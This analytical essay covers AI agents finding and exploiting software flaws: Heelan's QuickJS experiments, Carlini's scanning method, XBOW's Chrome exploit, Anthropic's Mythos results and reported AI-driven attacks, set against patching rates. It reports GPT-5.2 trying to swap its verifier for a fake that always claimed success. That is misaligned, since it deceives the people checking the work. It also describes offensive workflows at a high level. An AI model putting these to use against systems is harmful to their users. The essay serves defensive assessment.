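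Ptacek argues that researchers spend about 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous jigsaw puzzles, which agents can now solve however tedious they are. Much of the world's software has been safe only because few people were good enough to attack it, and those few preferred prestigious targets such as browsers. With agents, attackers no longer have to choose among targets. Ptacek was paid to find and exploit flaws for 15 years, and he remembers that the finds with the most impact tended to be boring.

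His main example is the method of Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. For each source file in a project, a short script asks Claude to find an exploitable flaw, starting from that file. The different starting points send the runs through different parts of the code, whereas Heelan's 100 runs all began from the same text. A second script then gives each report to a new run as if it had come from a stranger, and asks Claude to verify it. This automates the triage that would have taken Heelan 25 hours. Ptacek puts the method's success rate at almost 100%, but he doesn't define success or say how many reports the second step rejected, so Schneier's question applies here too.

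None of the experienced researchers Ptacek consulted disagreed with the direction of his forecast, but some disputed how far the change would go. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult, and thought people who could use formal methods and program analysis would still have the advantage. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been written down, and doubted that agents would rediscover them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves a role for the very best researchers.

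That concession brings him closer to Heelan, who was writing about o3 for "expert-level" researchers. Both could be right if the best researchers gain a powerful tool while agents take over the more routine work. Heelan himself had moved toward using agents by January 2026, when one he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 found the flaw for his next experiment.

People with no training can already do some of the routine work. Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how he, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, found a real flaw in six hours with two free AI models. One of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, steered him towards file-management plugins for WordPress, the website software. He chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use, and searched its code for terms the model gave him, at first without knowing what they meant. The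 flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes to the site. A security company validated his report within 24 hours.

This one success shows that a person can now find some real flaws without being able to read the code, which goes well beyond Heelan's description of a tool that makes experts more efficient. But the person who found this flaw had deliberately avoided heavily examined targets such as Linux, and the flaw belongs to a well-known class, so the case doesn't show that a novice could have found the ksmbd bug.

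Experts still seem to get more out of the same kind of tool. In autumn 2025, while curl was still receiving large amounts of slop, Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with several AI-assisted scanners. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome", and Willison counted 49 completed code changes that credited them. Willison took this as a sign that the tools work much better for experienced professionals. A year later, experts' advantage had narrowed in at least one respect. Stenberg says that building an input to prove a flaw, which used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job, now takes "a prompt or two".

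Demand for people who can judge and repair flaws has grown. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and the kernel's security list had to add maintainers. Their jobs are different from the one Ptacek expects to disappear, and researchers who only search for common kinds of bug have less reason to feel safe than Heelan's experts do.

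## How fast Heelan expects attack and defence to change

Heelan's second post is about exploits, which he had spent most of his academic career trying to generate automatically. After the o3 experiment, he thought language models could make an expert more efficient. By January 2026, he thought agents might soon do much of an attacker's work without an expert, and he wanted people to prepare before this was certain.

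### The QuickJS experiment

QuickJS is a small interpreter for JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. An agent Heelan built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unreported use-after-free in it. He then gave other agents, some running Opus 4.5 and some OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a report of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and told them to write a working exploit. *Anamnesis*, his technical write-up, explains that the instructions described the task and the tools but gave no advice on exploitation. There was also no published exploit for the agents to copy.

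Heelan varied the protections around the interpreter and what the exploit had to achieve, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios, and most scenarios took them less than an hour. Each model normally had ten runs per scenario, with a limit of 30 million tokens per run. Reaching that limit with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, so ten full runs would cost about $300.

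In the hardest scenario, Heelan combined the most protections and removed the interpreter's own functions for using files and the operating system. He also doubled the token limit. GPT-5.2 succeeded after just over three hours and 50 million tokens, which cost about $50. Four agents were running at once, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

GPT-5.2 solved every scenario, and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. This is weaker evidence against Opus than two failures would be, because Heelan didn't run it on the hardest scenario after seeing it struggle with similar ones. It failed all ten runs of the other, which at the 95% confidence level is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. Heelan warns that ten runs are too few to rank the models. He also stopped three of the experiments, including the hardest, once a model had succeeded, so they show that an agent can write the exploit but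 not how often it would.

Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about 74,000 lines of code, roughly a tenth as many as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. He thinks models can probably exploit the larger interpreters "either now or in the near future", but says nobody can be sure without using the tokens to try. He also cautions that the agents found no new general way to defeat the protections. They used known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, and combined them in new ways. GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, though he suspects that some professionals know it.

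heise online's *AI and Security* finds the study credible because Heelan documented his methods, released his prompts and tools, and discussed the limits of his results. It adds that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford to multiply the $50 run by a thousand.

### Tokens instead of hackers

Heelan calls a task industrialised when an organisation's success at it depends on how many tokens it can use. For this to happen, he says, an agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and a model good enough to make sensible decisions. There must also be a verifier, a fast and accurate automatic test of whether a solution works.

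Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. The agent can attack a private copy of the program any number of times without anyone noticing the failures. Verification is easy because an exploit makes something happen that the program should prevent, and the verifier only has to check whether it happened. In the shell scenarios, Heelan's verifier waited for a network connection, which QuickJS can't make in normal operation, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked.

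A verifier of this kind removes most of the triage that made o3's reports laborious to use. Without one, Heelan writes, an agent given a hard target returns "all sorts of false positives and other nonsense". But the agent may attack the verifier instead of the target. In one scenario, Heelan used Opus 4.5 to check whether the exploit broke a rule against depending on memory locations fixed in advance. During one run, GPT-5.2 tried to replace the software that called Opus with a fake that always reported success.

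Heelan has two pieces of evidence for the claim that more tokens bring more results. OpenAI had said that Aardvark, its project for finding flaws, found more and better bugs as it used more tokens. In his own experiment, Heelan could keep solving harder scenarios by spending more, until the limit was his budget rather than the models. However, six scenarios are too few to show how quickly the cost rises with difficulty, which matters a great deal for a target as large as a browser.

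### Work inside a victim's network

An attacker who has a working exploit still has to get into a network, move between machines, keep access and copy data out. Heelan sees an important difference between these steps and developing the exploit, because an agent can't find the whole solution in private and then use it. It has to do part of the search on the victim's systems, where one wrong action can alert the defenders, who may remove the agent and end the operation.

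More tokens may not help an attacker if a failed attempt alerts the target. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion takes 20 actions and each has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An attacker who wants one particular ministry's files can't just run the agent again after it fails, because the ministry is now on guard. A criminal who will take anybody's files can try 100 companies and expect about 36 successes. So this kind of work could be industrialised for indiscriminate crime well before it is for espionage, a distinction Heelan doesn't draw.

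Heelan's proposed indicator, or "canary", of progress on this part of the work is whether companies successfully sell agents that use general-purpose models to do site reliability engineering. Site reliability engineers keep a company's production systems running. Like intruders, they work on live systems where some mistakes, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. Models that can do their job can therefore probably do more of an intruder's job too. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated site reliability engineering.

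The indicator could easily give its warning too late, because a criminal may be happy with an agent that fails on most of its victims, while a company won't buy one that destroys one database in twenty. On the other hand, an engineer's agent has permission to be in the system and nobody is trying to catch it, so success at that job would not prove that a model can stay hidden.

### What Heelan expects, and what he calls speculation

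Heelan is most confident about finding flaws and writing exploits. He thinks people can already trade tokens for results in both, and would be more surprised if language models didn't industrialise them than if they did. For the rest of an intrusion, he says "we have to speculate", because there is little public information on how models perform in real networks. Anthropic reported that a Chinese hacking team used Anthropic's models to orchestrate attacks, but Heelan concludes from this only that organisations are trying to use models this way. He adds that it would be odd to expect models to automate coding and reliability work but remain unable to hack.

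Heelan's main recommendation is to start assuming that token throughput, meaning how many tokens an attacker can use over time, will soon limit its ability to develop exploits, break into networks and stay there. He offers this as a planning assumption, arguing that it is better to prepare for something that never happens than to be unprepared if it does. His experiment doesn't provide enough support to treat the part about networks as a forecast.

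Heelan gives no date beyond "the near future" and does not forecast how quickly defence will improve. As of August 2026 he had published nothing else on his blog that year, so his opinion of the models released since January is unknown.

### Whether defenders gain as much

One objection to the forecast is that defenders can use the same agents. A software company can run them on its own code before each release, as many already do with fuzzers, and fix the flaws that an attacker's agents would have found. The company also has the design documents and can change the design.

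The usual reply is that an attacker needs one flaw while a defender has to fix them all. How much this matters depends on spending. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each run of an agent finds any given one with probability p. The defender makes n runs and immediately fixes everything they find, and then the attacker makes m runs. If all these events are independent, the attacker finds at least one remaining flaw with probability

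1 − [1 − (1 − p)^n (1 − (1 − p)^m)]^N.

With 20 flaws, p = 0.02 and 100 runs on each side, the attacker succeeds 91% of the time. If the defender makes 300 runs instead, the figure drops to 4%. The attacker has an advantage when both sides make the same number of runs, but under these assumptions a defender can overcome it by making three times as many. The least realistic assumption is that the defender fixes everything immediately. Flaws that no model can find would also survive, although the attacker's models couldn't find them either.

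*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* argues that agents currently favour attackers. It predicts that exploits will become a cheap commodity and that developers will receive a flood of valid reports, and it calls automatic patching the most essential thing to develop. Anthropic also expects a difficult transition, but thinks defenders will benefit more in the end, as they did from fuzzers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but are now a standard part of defence. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the models in question, though its warning about the short term is unlikely to help sales.

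### Trials on harder targets

The other common objection is that QuickJS is a toy compared with a browser. Heelan largely concedes this, which is why he ended his post by asking AI companies to use unknown flaws to attack real, hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox. He wanted them to publish how many billions of tokens they used and how many exploits resulted, and he would accept a result of zero if the number of tokens was very large. He thought nobody had a clear idea of what current models could do, because most evaluations used old flaws, artificial environments or hacking competition exercises.

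Heelan asked government AI security institutes to look for gaps in the companies' tests and help close them. His example of a gap was the software inside routers and internet-connected cameras. He was almost certain that an agent built on either of his two models could produce working exploits for a large number of these devices with less than a week of work.

Anthropic provided a partial answer on 7 April 2026, less than three months later. Its researchers had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with the new Claude Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts, so the success rate is unclear, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

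The target was real browser code, which answers much of the objection that such tests use toy targets. But according to a footnote, the test environment lacked Firefox's process sandbox, which confines a compromised web page, and its other defences. Mozilla had also already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox. A success in this test is therefore only one part of an attack on a real Firefox user.

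Other results in the same article come closer to what Heelan asked for. Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched. In a broader test, the model ran once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects and gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 had gained full control of none. Anthropic also reported that about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, although these were flaws and not finished exploits.

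Outsiders have begun to test the same skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark that the security company Bugcrowd launched in May with experts from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark scores how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in Chrome. Mythos did markedly better than GPT-5.5 in the first results.

In August, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security company XBOW, used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to build an exploit for a complete, current version of Chrome. The exploit used three previously unknown flaws and was built in six days. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker's code to run on their Windows computer, outside Chrome's sandboxes. The AI charges were about $40,000, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Google fixed the flaws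 and paid its maximum reward of $250,000.

This is the best reply so far to the objection about QuickJS, and it came within seven months of Heelan's post. It cost roughly 270 times as much as his hardest scenario, though the two aren't closely comparable, since XBOW's agents also had to find the flaws and used a newer model. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that such an exploit used to take a team of four six to nine months.

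The six days followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first complete Chrome exploit had taken two months. The Hacker News reports that people chose the targets, gave the agents background information, questioned their findings and selected the parts for the final exploit. Because it still needed this human help, exploit writing against Chrome was not yet industrialised by Heelan's definition. Someone with $40,000 but no expertise could not have expected the same result. But one expert did in a week what had recently taken a team most of a year, and this alone makes the number of skilled people less of a limit.

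### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Evidence about real attackers is less detailed. Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this.

On 16 November, Google said its analysts had found an operation with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). A group of agents watched for security patches in widely used software, worked out what each fix revealed, drafted an exploit and ran it. Other scripts explored the victim's network and installed tools to keep access. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites.

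If Google is right, attackers had automated some of the work that Heelan called speculative ten months earlier. But the operation left noisy traces, the weakness he had expected to matter inside a network. It might have done badly against a victim who was watching closely, though these attackers don't seem to have needed any particular victim.

Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This fits Heelan's forecast for exploits, but the count covers only detected zero-days and includes some exploited without AI. After PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, apparently without a verifier.

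Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a more mundane picture. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's post of 24 November, which reports more AI-assisted attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness. The attackers use freely available hacking frameworks with cheap models to find weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. These tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little, but they are noisy. The NCSC thinks good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

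So most of the rise that the NCSC describes didn't depend on sophisticated exploits like those in Heelan's experiment. The rise still supports his more general point, since an attacker can now search many more systems without hiring more people. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

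### The pace of repair

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
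| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, and the 629 known patches amount to 12% of the reports. The denominator is uncertain because the 3,225 direct reports may include false positives. At most 34% of the 1,862 reviewed reports had a known patch, and that assumes every patch came from a reviewed report.

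The models are finding flaws faster than people can process them. Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step, and about 4,100 confirmed findings had not yet gone to maintainers. In April, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. By November, known patches still came to only 1.7% of all candidate flaws.

We can't tell from the count how long a typical repair takes, because the totals combine reports made months ago with those made the previous week. Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator. Some maintainers may also have decided that a real bug isn't worth fixing, and Anthropic may not know of every fix. The count also covers only open-source projects that one company chose to examine, not a sample of all software.

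Larger projects can patch much faster. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in a speech that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials said at the time that they had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. A project with a few volunteers can't patch at anything like that rate, even if its code is just as widely used.

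Heelan's two conditions help explain why repair is slower. An agent can search for a fix, but verifying one is much harder than verifying an exploit. A test can show that the original input no longer causes a crash, but not that the program is now safe or that everything else still works. Heelan's first patch for ksmbd dealt with the flaw he knew about but left a gap that o3's reports later exposed.

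A released fix also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers publish a fix, whether or not users have it. The patch can put anyone who hasn't updated at greater risk, since the system Google described started from new patches.
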